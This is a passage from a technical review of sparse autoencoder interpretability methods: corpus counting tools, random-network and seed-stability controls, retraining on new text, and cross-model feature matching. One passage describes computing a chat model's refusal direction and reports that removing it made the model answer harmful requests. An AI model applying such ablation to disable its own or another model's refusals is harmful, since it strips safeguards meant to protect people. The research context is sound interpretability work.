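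The Pile index uses the Llama 2 tokenizer, and a query must match whole tokens. A search for "a" counts only the separate word, not every letter "a". A search for "pone" could miss the journal abbreviation in "@pone.0082392" because no space comes before it. Base64 has the same problem, because how it splits into tokens depends on where the string begins.

*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by indexing the raw bytes of the text. It also compresses the index to 44% of the size of the corpus, whereas the original kind of suffix array takes up about six times as much space as the text. The service covers the Pile, a filtered web corpus called DCLM-baseline and seven monthly Common Crawl collections from January to July 2025, according to its *API Endpoint* page. Searches are case-sensitive, so "Advertisement" and "ADVERTISEMENT" need separate counts. Infini-gram mini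 is the better choice for licence text, citation keys and base64.

A count is useful once it is divided by the size of the corpus. Bricken and colleagues estimated that PLOS journal abbreviations make up at least 0.01% of the Pile's tokens, which would be about 38 million of the 383 billion tokens in infini-gram's index. The figure is rough because the two used different tokenizers, but a count of 1 million would still mean that either the estimate or the description was wrong. Both services index the original Pile, so their counts are too high for the Pythia models trained on the deduplicated version.

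The same calculation can be used to compare corpora. If a string is common in the Pile and nearly absent from the 2025 crawls and DCLM-baseline, a feature for it is more likely to be tied to the Pile. If the rates are similar, the feature may still depend on copied text, but many other models will have been trained on that text too. Differences in text extraction can distort the comparison. Xu and colleagues extracted the crawled pages with one program, so a low count for "Advertisement" might mean that the program removed the word rather than that websites stopped using it.

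Exact search misses passages that vary slightly from the query. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) represents words as vectors and finds approximate matches, allowing for replaced, added or missing words. On FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of these approximate searches took less than 0.28 seconds. The method suits licence headers and other boilerplate with small variations. It is less likely to help with base64 or citation keys, which have no synonyms. The index for FineWeb-Edu takes up 21.6 terabytes, so indexing another large corpus is a substantial job.

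GPT-2's training corpus, WebText, is unreleased, so researchers have to search OpenWebText instead and can only estimate the count. infini-gram's public list of indexes doesn't include OpenWebText, but *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes building a local infini-gram index of it, so anyone with enough disk space can make this estimate.

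Researchers need no substitute corpus for models whose training data is fully open. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) matches the output of OLMo models word for word against their entire training data, which for the largest OLMo 2 model is 4.6 trillion tokens from all stages of training. The tool retrieves at most ten documents for each matching passage, so it is good for finding where a phrase came from but can't count how often it occurs. The infini-gram index of the same data can provide that count. Dolma 3, the open corpus behind the newer Olmo 3 models, has 9.3 trillion tokens (InfoQ, 2025).

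Liu and colleagues warn that a document matching a model's output did not necessarily cause that output. Similarly, if a feature's trigger string occurs many times in the training corpus, the model had many chances to learn it, but the feature might have formed from related text even if that string had never occurred.

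## Retraining the dictionary: untrained networks, new seeds and new text

Running an existing dictionary on other text shows where a feature is active, but not what the SAE needed to learn it. To find out, a researcher can change one ingredient, retrain the SAE and look for the feature in the new dictionary. The ingredient can be the language model's learned weights, the seed that sets the SAE's random starting values, or the dictionary's training text. None of these controls requires pretraining a second language model, so they take much less compute than comparing models trained on different corpora.

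### Dictionaries from untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing from any corpus. If an SAE trained on its activations has a feature like the one under study, the tokenizer, the architecture and the dictionary training text are enough to produce that feature.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens of RedPajama and compared five versions of each model:

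- the trained model;
- the model at step 0, before any training;
- a model with every weight redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens at the input and output) left in place;
- a noise control, in which the trained model receives a fresh random vector every time a token occurs, so the same word never looks the same twice.

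A Llama model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features sampled from each SAE. It was then given passages with some tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the feature was active on the marked tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider in small models. Randomised versions of Pythia-70M had relatively low scores, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that explanation scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. A good explanation score is therefore weaker evidence of learning in a large model than in a small one.

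The features from the random networks show how this can happen. One in layer 12 of the step-0 model responds to "trainers", whether the word means tennis coaches or running shoes. Another responds to "papers", including court papers and sandpaper. A third, from the version with trained embeddings, responds to "lat" in "latimes" and in the surname "Dovlatov". Each has a simple description that is easy to confirm, but the feature only detects a token.

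To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues used token entropy. Let $\pi_i(v)$ be the share of feature $i$'s total activation, over its top examples, that falls on vocabulary token $v$. Then

$$H_i = -\sum_v \pi_i(v)\,\log \pi_i(v)$$

The entropy is zero if all the activation falls on one token, and $\log n$ if it is spread evenly over $n$ tokens. In the trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. The noise control had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone does not show that a feature is abstract. Unlike the others, the trained models had some features with both high entropy and a good explanation score.

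A random network can produce interpretable features because it treats each token consistently. Random weights scramble a token's vector in much the same way each time the token occurs. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a single matrix. If the input is $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ has few non-zero entries, then multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

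An SAE can still find the same few causes, but in new directions. In toy experiments, random MLPs also seemed to make their inputs easier to reconstruct from a few features. Heap and colleagues left open which of the two effects matters more in a transformer.

If a feature has a counterpart in an untrained network, the language model did not have to learn anything for the feature to appear. The feature can still be specific to the text the SAE was trained on. For example, an SAE trained on a randomly initialized GPT-2 with OpenWebText might well have a feature for "Advertisement", a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary, because the word is common in OpenWebText.

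If the feature has no counterpart in the untrained network's dictionary, the language model's training probably contributed something, such as using earlier tokens to interpret the current one. The result doesn't show which text the model learned this from. A feature for base64 strings that decode to readable text and a feature for the subject of a sentence could both be missing from an untrained network, though only the first is a plausible quirk of the corpus.

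### A single-token baseline

Many features of random networks detect single tokens. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) tested how far the current token also explains features in a trained model, using Bloom's layer 8 dictionary for GPT-2 small. They gave the model each vocabulary token on its own, after the marker that begins a text, and recorded which features became active. They found that 76% of the features became active for at least one token. They estimated that 35 to 45% of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs.

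They also labelled the first 21 features in the dictionary by hand. Nine were for a single word or word fragment, such as "Pier", "told" or "recipe", and four more were for a small set of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years".

Dooms and Wilhelm attribute this to two things. Some short sequences are over a million times more common in OpenWebText than others, so they dominate the SAE's average loss. The last few tokens also largely determine the activation vector, even in later layers. When Dooms and Wilhelm gave GPT-2 small only the last three tokens of a passage, the resulting vector was generally a fair approximation of the one from the full passage.

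A feature that responds to a lone token may still depend on context in ordinary text. To measure how much, let $f_n$ be the feature's activation at position $n$, where the token is $t_n$. Let $\bar f(t)$ be its average activation on token $t$, and $\bar f$ its average over all tokens. The share of the variance that the current token accounts for is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n \big(f_n - \bar f(t_n)\big)^2}{\sum_n \big(f_n - \bar f\big)^2}$$

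If the $R^2$ is close to 1, a table with one number per token would nearly reproduce the SAE's activations. If it is close to 0, the activations depend on the context. The averages should come from one half of the text and the $R^2$ from the other half, because the average for a token that occurs only once would otherwise match its activation exactly.

Dooms and Wilhelm added such a table to the SAE itself. It adds a learned vector for the current token to the reconstruction, so the features no longer have to supply it. In the resulting dictionaries, fewer than 5% of features responded to any single token on its own, and the SAEs needed about 25% fewer active features for the same reconstruction quality. If a feature disappears when the SAE has this table, it was probably there to reconstruct a common token, while a feature that returns adds something that the current token does not supply.

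### Matching features across seeds

The second control keeps the language model and the text and changes only the SAE's seed. The new dictionary lists its features in a different order, so the researcher first has to find each feature's counterpart. Decoder directions have length one, so the cosine similarity of feature $i$ in the first dictionary and feature $j$ in the second is

$$S_{ij} = \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}'_j$$

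The similarity is 1 if the two directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. One-to-one matching gives every feature exactly one partner and makes the total similarity as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, can compute this matching. A looser rule pairs each feature with the one most similar to it and allows several features to share a partner.

The two rules can disagree when a feature splits. Suppose one dictionary has separate base64 features for letters and digits, with similarities of 0.80 and 0.75 to the only base64 feature in another dictionary. The looser rule counts both as matched, but one-to-one matching has to pair one of them with a different feature, probably an unrelated one. Such disagreements seem rare in practice. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) applied both rules to the same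 dictionaries and got nearly identical sets of matched features.

Most studies count a pair as matched if the similarity is at least 0.7, which is far above chance. Random directions in $d$ dimensions have cosine similarities with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.036 for GPT-2 small, and the closest of 24,576 random directions to a given feature would have a similarity of only about 0.16. Real features cluster more than random directions, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the threshold by rotating a whole dictionary at random, which keeps the angles between its features but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. No rotated pair reached 0.7.

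Even so, two directions with a similarity of 0.7 can differ meaningfully, because about half of each one's squared length ($1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$) is at right angles to the other. Lim and colleagues therefore checked whether matched features are active in the same places. The median activation correlation of matched pairs was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for each feature's second-best match. Matching by direction works only if both SAEs use the same model's activations, because separately trained models have different coordinates.

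### Features that come back with a new seed

The share of features that reappear when a dictionary is retrained varies widely. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in the other dictionary, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this strict rule, two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features, and two of 32,768 features for Pythia-160M shared 42%. When they trained nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and as more features were active at once, and it rose with longer training.

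The unmatched Pythia-160M feature for legal wording had an average similarity of only 0.27 to its nearest partner. Another unmatched feature, for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, had a similarity of 0.10 to its partner, though its explanation scored 0.87. Even a feature that looks like a clear product of the Pile's legal text can therefore be missing from a dictionary trained with a new seed. Paulo and Belrose chose these examples because they had good explanations in one dictionary and poor ones in the other, so they don't show how often this happens.

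Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and, for each feature, measured the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contained a match. The average share was about 0.75. About 52% of features were stable, with a match in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. More training did not remove the unstable group, which was still about 8% of the dictionary after 10 billion tokens.

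The type of SAE also matters, as their comparison at similar levels of sparsity shows:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries are of the first type, so the TopK figures probably overstate how much those dictionaries depend on the seed. Poorly chosen settings can have a larger effect than the type of SAE. In Lim and colleagues' dictionaries for Pythia-70M, 64% of features had a match in both other seeds when 64 features were active per token, but only 3% did when 256 were active. With 256 active, most features hardly ever fired, and only about 16% of the rest were stable. All the SAEs also saw the text in the same order, which probably inflated these figures somewhat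 by making features easier to match.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. Explanations of unstable features more often described spelling, such as words starting with "Tro" or "wr", while those of stable features more often described phrases, such as "no longer" or "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. A feature for a corpus quirk such as the rare fragment "pone" looks more like the unstable features, so its absence from a second dictionary would not be very surprising.

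Switching off unstable features also harms the model's reconstructions and predictions much less than switching off stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found this even though they switched off four times as many unstable features, to make up for their lower density.

### Different axes for the same space

A feature may not reappear in a retrained dictionary even if that dictionary represents the same information. Suppose three features of one dictionary are at right angles. A second dictionary could span the same three-dimensional space with different features, one of which points equally between the original three. Its similarity to each of them would be $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$, so it would match none of them.

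Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that this happens in GPT-2. The unstable features occupied fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones, about 59 to 65% of the residual stream's width compared with 80 to 81%. The main directions of the unstable features in one dictionary also accounted well for the unstable features in another, so the space these features covered stayed largely the same even though the individual features changed with the seed.

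Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but the features in the plane had matches only about a quarter of the time. This shows that shared low-dimensional structure is enough to make features unstable, though they don't claim that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

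Seed stability also distinguishes trained networks from untrained ones, which explanation scores often fail to do. In SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the stable share of features fell sharply, though many features still had high explanation scores. A single dictionary from a random network is therefore a poor baseline for a particular feature, and it takes several to establish that the feature doesn't appear there.

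When a feature reappears with a new SAE seed, its presence is not an accident of the SAE's starting weights. As with a new seed for the language model, this is not evidence about whether the feature is specific to a corpus. When a feature does not reappear, it is probably because the SAE can divide up the activations in more than one way. If a feature has a match in a share $p$ of possible dictionaries, the chance that $n$ new ones all lack a match is $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.5$, that chance is one half for one new dictionary and one in eight for three.

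Readers who have only one public dictionary can roughly estimate which features are stable without retraining. Lim and colleagues found that the best single predictor is crowding, a feature's average similarity to the ten nearest features in its own dictionary. More crowded features tend to be more stable, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Given one stable and one unstable feature, crowding identifies the stable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for density. A predictor that combined crowding with five other statistics reached 87% on Pythia-70M. It reached 77% on GPT-2 small, but only after the researchers rescaled the statistics for that model.

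### How much text the SAE needs

An SAE may lack a feature simply because it was trained on too little text. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. The table gives the results for ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the number of active features per batch of tokens. "Same partner" means that a feature's encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in the reference dictionary. A strict match also required both similarities to exceed 0.7.

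| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, strict match | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

These figures measure the effect of more data, not of a new seed. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matched features have the same index in both dictionaries, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same weights. If so, SAEs with different seeds might agree even less.

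A shared partner without high similarity is a weak match. In one example pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the feature from the smaller run responded to medical topics such as cancer, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code. Reconstruction quality was often close to that of the reference by 25 million tokens, even though most BatchTopK features still had no strict match at that point. A short retraining run can therefore do well on the usual measures and still be useless for deciding whether a particular feature has vanished.

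### Training the SAE on new text

The third control keeps the model's weights fixed and trains the dictionary on different text. Of the three, only this control tests whether a feature appears because of the dictionary's training text.

Two SAEs for Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chatbot model, show how much the text can matter. Both had 32,768 features, the same settings and 400 million tokens of training. One learned from the Pile without its copyrighted parts, and the other from LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations. The question was how well each dictionary captured the model's refusal direction, which is the difference between two averages:

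$$\mathbf{r} = \overline{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{harmful}} - \overline{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Each average covers activations at the end of an instruction, before the model replies. Computing $\mathbf{r}$ does not require an SAE, so $\mathbf{r}$ is an independent record of something the model represents.

It took more than 32 features from the Pile dictionary to approximate $\mathbf{r}$ better than a single feature from the chat dictionary did. That feature is active mainly at the end of harmful requests. The most similar feature in the Pile dictionary seems broader and is often active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". Removing the chat feature's direction from the model's activations reduced refusals more than removing the Pile feature's direction did.

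A likely explanation is that harmful instructions to a chatbot are rare in the Pile, although violent subjects are common, so a feature for such instructions would do little to reduce the SAE's loss. The training text mattered more than the version of the model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chats reconstructed $\mathbf{r}$ better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile. But this comparison used one small model and one SAE per text, so the seed could account for some of the difference.

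Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a theory of which features an SAE should still learn when its training text changes. They assume that a model builds its activations from a fixed set of features, only a few of which are present at a time. Under this and some further conditions, they prove that larger SAEs recover more of these features, starting with those most prevalent in the training text. Two SAEs trained on different texts should then share the features that are prevalent in both texts.

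One study trained SAEs on five bodies of text for embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector. Pairs of dictionaries shared 26 to 59% of their features, so many features reappear when the training text changes, but a large share do not. The directions found by principal component analysis, an older method that looks for the greatest variation, usually had no overlap and never more than 15%. The range for SAEs overlaps with the figures for new seeds in Llama and Pythia, but the models and settings differ too much for a direct comparison.

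According to the theory, training a larger dictionary should eventually recover a missing feature if its trigger still occurs in the new text. About 70% of the features in Peng and colleagues' 4,096-feature dictionaries had matches in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agree less, but the two results are compatible if the common features persist while the added ones vary with the seed. The theory makes an exception for two features that always occur together in the text, which no SAE can separate. This matters for boilerplate. If "Advertisement" always comes with the same line breaks, for example, an SAE trained on that text can't be used to determine whether the model represents the two separately.

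### Designing the comparison

Replacing the whole corpus changes many things at once. A cleaner test is to retrain the SAE after removing most instances of the suspected quirk, for example nine out of ten licence headers, and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. Removing every instance would show little, since an SAE can't learn a feature for something absent from its training data. If the feature still appears, it does not depend on the original amount of repetition. If it disappears while other features of similar stability remain, the repetition is probably why the SAE learned it.

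Each version of the text needs several dictionaries trained with different seeds, since a feature can vanish by chance. Suppose a feature appears in all three dictionaries trained on the original text and in none of the three trained on the thinned text. If the text made no difference, a feature that appeared in three of the six dictionaries would have a one in 20 chance of showing this pattern. With two dictionaries for each text, the corresponding chance would be one in six.

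The SAE should also start from random weights. When a researcher fine-tuned a general dictionary for Gemma 2B on textbooks, its encoder hardly changed and its features kept their old interpretations. A quirk could also survive fine-tuning only because it was in the dictionary at the start.

### Text that the model wrote

Another option is to train the SAE on text that the language model generates itself. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that SAEs are unstable partly because their training text includes material that the model never learned to handle. They had each model write its own corpus, starting every document from nothing but the marker that begins a text. For GPT-2 small, this produced about 111 million tokens. They then trained two SAEs with different seeds on each body of text and measured the share of features with a one-to-one match:

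| Model | Self-generated text | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.526 | 0.541 | 0.521 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.552 | 0.578 | 0.579 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.388 | 0.389 | 0.423 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.184 | 0.222 | 0.225 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.091 | 0.107 | 0.094 |

Self-generated text did not beat the Pile for any model, and it beat FineWeb only for GPT-2. The difference between self-generated text and the Pile in GPT-2 is about 180 of 12,288 features. With one pair of seeds per text, a difference that small could be due to chance. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is varied enough to cover what the models have learned, while their generated text was less varied than it should have been. Only 21% of GPT-2's vocabulary appeared as the first token of a generated document.

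Text further from pretraining gave their idea more support. For Pythia-2.8B, the shared fraction was 0.291 with self-generated text and between 0.128 and 0.223 with three collections of instructions and answers. For Pythia-1.4B, two of the three collections gave about 0.713, close to the 0.715 for self-generated text, and only the third was clearly lower, at 0.611. Unfamiliar text can therefore make a dictionary less stable, which is another reason to repeat each seed test on the new text.

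These experiments compare seeds within one kind of text, so they don't show which features would reappear in a dictionary trained on different text. Text generated by GPT-2 would also be a poor choice for testing this, because it may share WebText's quirks. For example, if GPT-2 learned from WebText to put "Advertisement" between paragraphs, its own stories may contain the word too. This similarity also makes the generated text a useful stand-in for WebText, which is unreleased.

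### Projecting activations on the old direction

A feature that disappears when the SAE is trained on new text may still be in the model, since the model's weights have not changed. Its trigger may be too rare in the new text for the SAE to learn a feature for it, the new dictionary may divide the same information differently, or the closest match may be just below the 0.7 threshold. Projecting activations onto the old feature's direction tests for the information without relying on the new dictionary.

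Let $\mathbf{d}_i$ be the old feature's decoder direction and $\mathbf{b}_d$ the old SAE's decoder bias. For each token, the projection is

$$s = \mathbf{d}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d)$$

The researcher calculates $s$ on tokens in the new text where the trigger occurs and on comparison tokens where it does not. If $s$ is clearly higher on the trigger tokens, the model still represents the difference along the old direction. Repeating the calculation on the old passages would only reproduce the old result.

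The projection is noisier than the feature's own activation because other features overlap with the same direction. Writing $\mathbf{e}$ for the old SAE's reconstruction error,

$$s = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j) + \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}$$

Suppose 50 other features are active in GPT-2 small, each with strength 3 and a random direction. The middle term then has a standard deviation of $3\sqrt{50}/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.77$. An activation of 5 would stand out on a single token, while an activation of 1 would show up only in an average over many tokens. The old encoder has learned to filter out some of this noise, so running the old SAE on the new text is a good first step. The projection is most useful when the old feature stays off, because it can reveal a signal too weak to pass the SAE's threshold.

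Activations carry so much information about the current token that many directions will separate "Advertisement" from other words, even in an untrained network. For a feature that is supposed to detect a page template, the comparison tokens should therefore be the same word in ordinary sentences. It also helps to repeat the calculation with a few hundred other directions from the old dictionary. If many of them separate the two groups as well as $\mathbf{d}_i$ does, the result is weak evidence about this feature.

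The same projection can show what happened to the information in the new dictionary. With $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ as the new SAE's reconstruction,

$$\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} = \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{d}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

Suppose the average projection is 4.0 higher on triggers than on comparison tokens. If 3.2 of that difference is in the first term, the new dictionary keeps most of the information in other features, and multiplying each feature's activation by its similarity to $\mathbf{d}_i$ shows which ones. If only 0.4 is in the first term, the new dictionary has lost nearly all of the information, even though it is still in the model's activations.

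If the projection doesn't separate the triggers, the model may represent them along another direction in the new text. The researcher can look for one by subtracting the average activation on comparison tokens from the average on triggers, as with the refusal direction, and then testing the result on passages that were not used to compute it. A clear separation shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test that, the researcher can remove the direction from the activations,

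$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

and measure whether the model's predictions after the trigger get worse. In the Qwen experiment, removing the refusal direction in this way made the model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise have refused, although the Pile dictionary had no close match for that direction.

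## Comparing models trained on different corpora

Retraining an SAE does not change what the language model has learned, so to test whether a feature depends on the pretraining corpus, a researcher has to look for it in another language model trained on different text. But most published comparisons either keep the same corpus and change the seed or architecture, or use models whose developers have not released their training data.

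### Activation correlation and the rotated baseline

Separately trained models have different coordinates, so comparing the directions of their features is meaningless. Researchers instead run both models over the same text and compare when the features are active. If $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ in one model and $g_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ in the other, their activation correlation is

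$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i-\mu_i)(g_j-\mu_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations over all tokens. The best match for feature $i$ is the feature $j$ with the highest correlation.

Suppose two features are rare and either on or off. If they are active on shares $p$ and $q$ of tokens, and active together on a share $r$, their correlation is roughly $r/\sqrt{pq}$.

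| What the other dictionary contains | Correlation of the best match |
|---|---|
| A feature active on exactly the same tokens | 1 |
| Two features that each cover half of the tokens | 0.71 |
| A broader feature, active on these tokens and on three times as many others | 0.5 |

A correlation of 0.7 can arise because one dictionary splits a feature that the other keeps whole, even if the two language models represent the same thing.

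The text used for matching must also contain the trigger. A feature with a density of 0.02% is active on about 200 tokens in a million, but on only six in 30,000. If a feature is never active in the sample, its standard deviation is zero and the correlation is undefined.

The best of many thousands of candidates will also have a positive correlation by chance, so the result needs a baseline. Gurnee and colleagues made one for neurons by replacing each layer of the other model with random mixtures of that layer's neurons, which is approximately a rotation. The mixtures carry the same information, but no single mixture has a special role. For a neuron $i$ and a set $M$ of other models, the excess correlation is

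$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_j \rho^{\,m}_{ij} - \max_j \bar\rho^{\,m}_{ij}\Big)$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a mixture. A high value means that the other models have an individual neuron that matches much better than any mixture does.

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in random seed, using 100 million tokens from the Pile's test set. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons had an excess correlation above 0.5. The paper reports this share as 1.23%, although the counts give 1.27%. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. The paper uses the 0.5 threshold for convenience and says no principled threshold exists.

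### Why agreement between seeds cannot settle the question

SAE features match across seeds much better than neurons do. The table shows the best matches between Bricken and colleagues' two one-layer models for the features they studied most closely, measured over about 41 million tokens.

| Feature in the first model | Correlation of the best match |
|---|---|
| PLOS journal abbreviations | 0.98 |
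| DNA sequences | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script | 0.92 |
| Arabic script | 0.91 |
| Base64, mainly letters | 0.85 |
| Median of all features | 0.72 |
| Median of all neurons | 0.46 |

The feature most likely to be a quirk of the Pile has the highest correlation, probably because both models learned from it. Bricken and colleagues do not make this argument, but they call agreement between seeds "the most minimal version of universality one could hope for".

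If a feature fails to recur when a model is retrained on the same corpus with a new seed, it is a poor candidate for a general feature, although the failure may come from the SAE. A feature that does recur may still be specific to the corpus. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found a universal neuron (one that recurs across seeds) that responds to medical text such as PubMed abstracts. It might depend on that training corpus, or it might form in any model trained on some medical text.

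Adding more seeds of the same kind would not help much, because a neuron that matches well in one of the four other copies of GPT-2 medium usually matches well in all of them. The gap between a neuron's highest and lowest best-match correlation across those copies averaged only 0.049.

Agreement on when features are active also differs from agreement on what they do. The logit weights of the two PLOS features have a negative correlation, because nearly all of those weights are noise and only the full stop has a high weight in both models. To combine the two kinds of agreement, Bricken and colleagues multiplied a feature's activation at each token by its logit weight for the token that actually comes next:

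$$a_i(n) = f_i(n)\, w_{i,\,t_{n+1}}$$

Here $t_{n+1}$ is the next token. Two features have similar values of $a$ if they help to predict the same tokens in the same places. In the one-layer models, this measure agreed well with activation correlation, so the comparison used activation correlation, which is simpler. Comparing $a$ becomes more useful when the corpora differ, since a model that has never seen a PLOS citation might still have a feature for the fragment "pone" without using it to predict a full stop.

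### Changing the architecture but keeping the Pile

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, which has no attention and instead carries information forward in a running state. Both models use the same tokenizer and were pretrained on the Pile. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 24,576 features on every layer, then searched all of Mamba's layers for the best match to each Pythia feature. They ran the same search on a second Pythia trained with a different seed, and on new SAEs for the original Pythia.

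| Text and models | New SAE seed | New model seed | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlimPajama, small models | 0.806 | 0.725 | 0.681 |
| GitHub code, small models | 0.806 | 0.782 | 0.745 |
| OpenWebText, small models | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.878 | 0.847 | 0.792 |

Each figure is the average correlation of the best matches. On SlimPajama, retraining only the SAE lowers the average to 0.806, consistent with the instability that Paulo and Belrose measured. A new model seed lowers it by a further 0.08, and a new architecture by a further 0.04. Chance can't explain these values, since random dictionaries with the same number of features and the same sparsity would very rarely average more than 0.196.

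More than 60% of Pythia's features matched a Mamba feature about as well as they matched one in the second Pythia, with a difference of less than 0.05. Architecture therefore seems to matter little for most features in this pair. Matches with RWKV, a third architecture, were weaker, averaging 0.61 from Pythia to RWKV and 0.49 from RWKV to Pythia.

These results don't show what would happen with another training corpus. Changing the text used for matching, as in the first three rows of the table, tests whether the measurement is robust, but it doesn't change the text Pythia and Mamba were trained on. A PLOS feature could match almost perfectly between the two architectures for the same reason it matched between two seeds.

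The matched pairs also suggest why the PLOS feature scores so highly. Wang and colleagues found that features with a correlation near 1 are usually very simple and respond to a single token. More complex features mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, because two models can have features for the same theme that respond most strongly to different examples of it. Features below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. A feature for "pone" is about as simple as a feature can be, while a feature for an abstract idea may score 0.5 even if every capable model has it. Ranking features by correlation would tend to put narrow quirks above general concepts.

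Wang and colleagues subtract a feature's correlation with its match in the second Pythia from its correlation with its match in Mamba. This removes most of the effect of complexity and leaves the effect of architecture. The same subtraction would work for comparing models trained on different corpora.

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, 2026) compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens and also found no systematic divergence. On a measure of how much two features' active tokens overlap, 99.98% of Mamba's features scored near the upper limit, so the measure can do little to separate general features from corpus-specific ones. These two models also share a training corpus, the Pile.

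### Comparing feature spaces within model families

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compares whole sets of features. It pairs features by activation correlation, then tests whether their decoder directions are arranged the same way in both models. It uses two measures. SVCCA reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions and finds the linear combinations that correlate most strongly between the two sets. The other measure compares the distances between features in one model with those in the other.

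The middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B had an SVCCA similarity of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. The agreement on distances was weaker, at 0.195. Some groups of related features were also similar across models. Between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, emotion features scored 0.83 and country features scored 0.72. Between the first and second generations of Gemma, country features scored only 0.39, which was not significantly better than chance.

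Lan and colleagues compare models only within the same family, because matching features by activation requires both models to have the same tokens. The two Pythia models were both trained on the Pile. Google and Meta have not released the pretraining corpora of Gemma and Llama, so the overlap between generations is unknown but probably large. Lan and colleagues took most of the activations for matching from OpenWebText.

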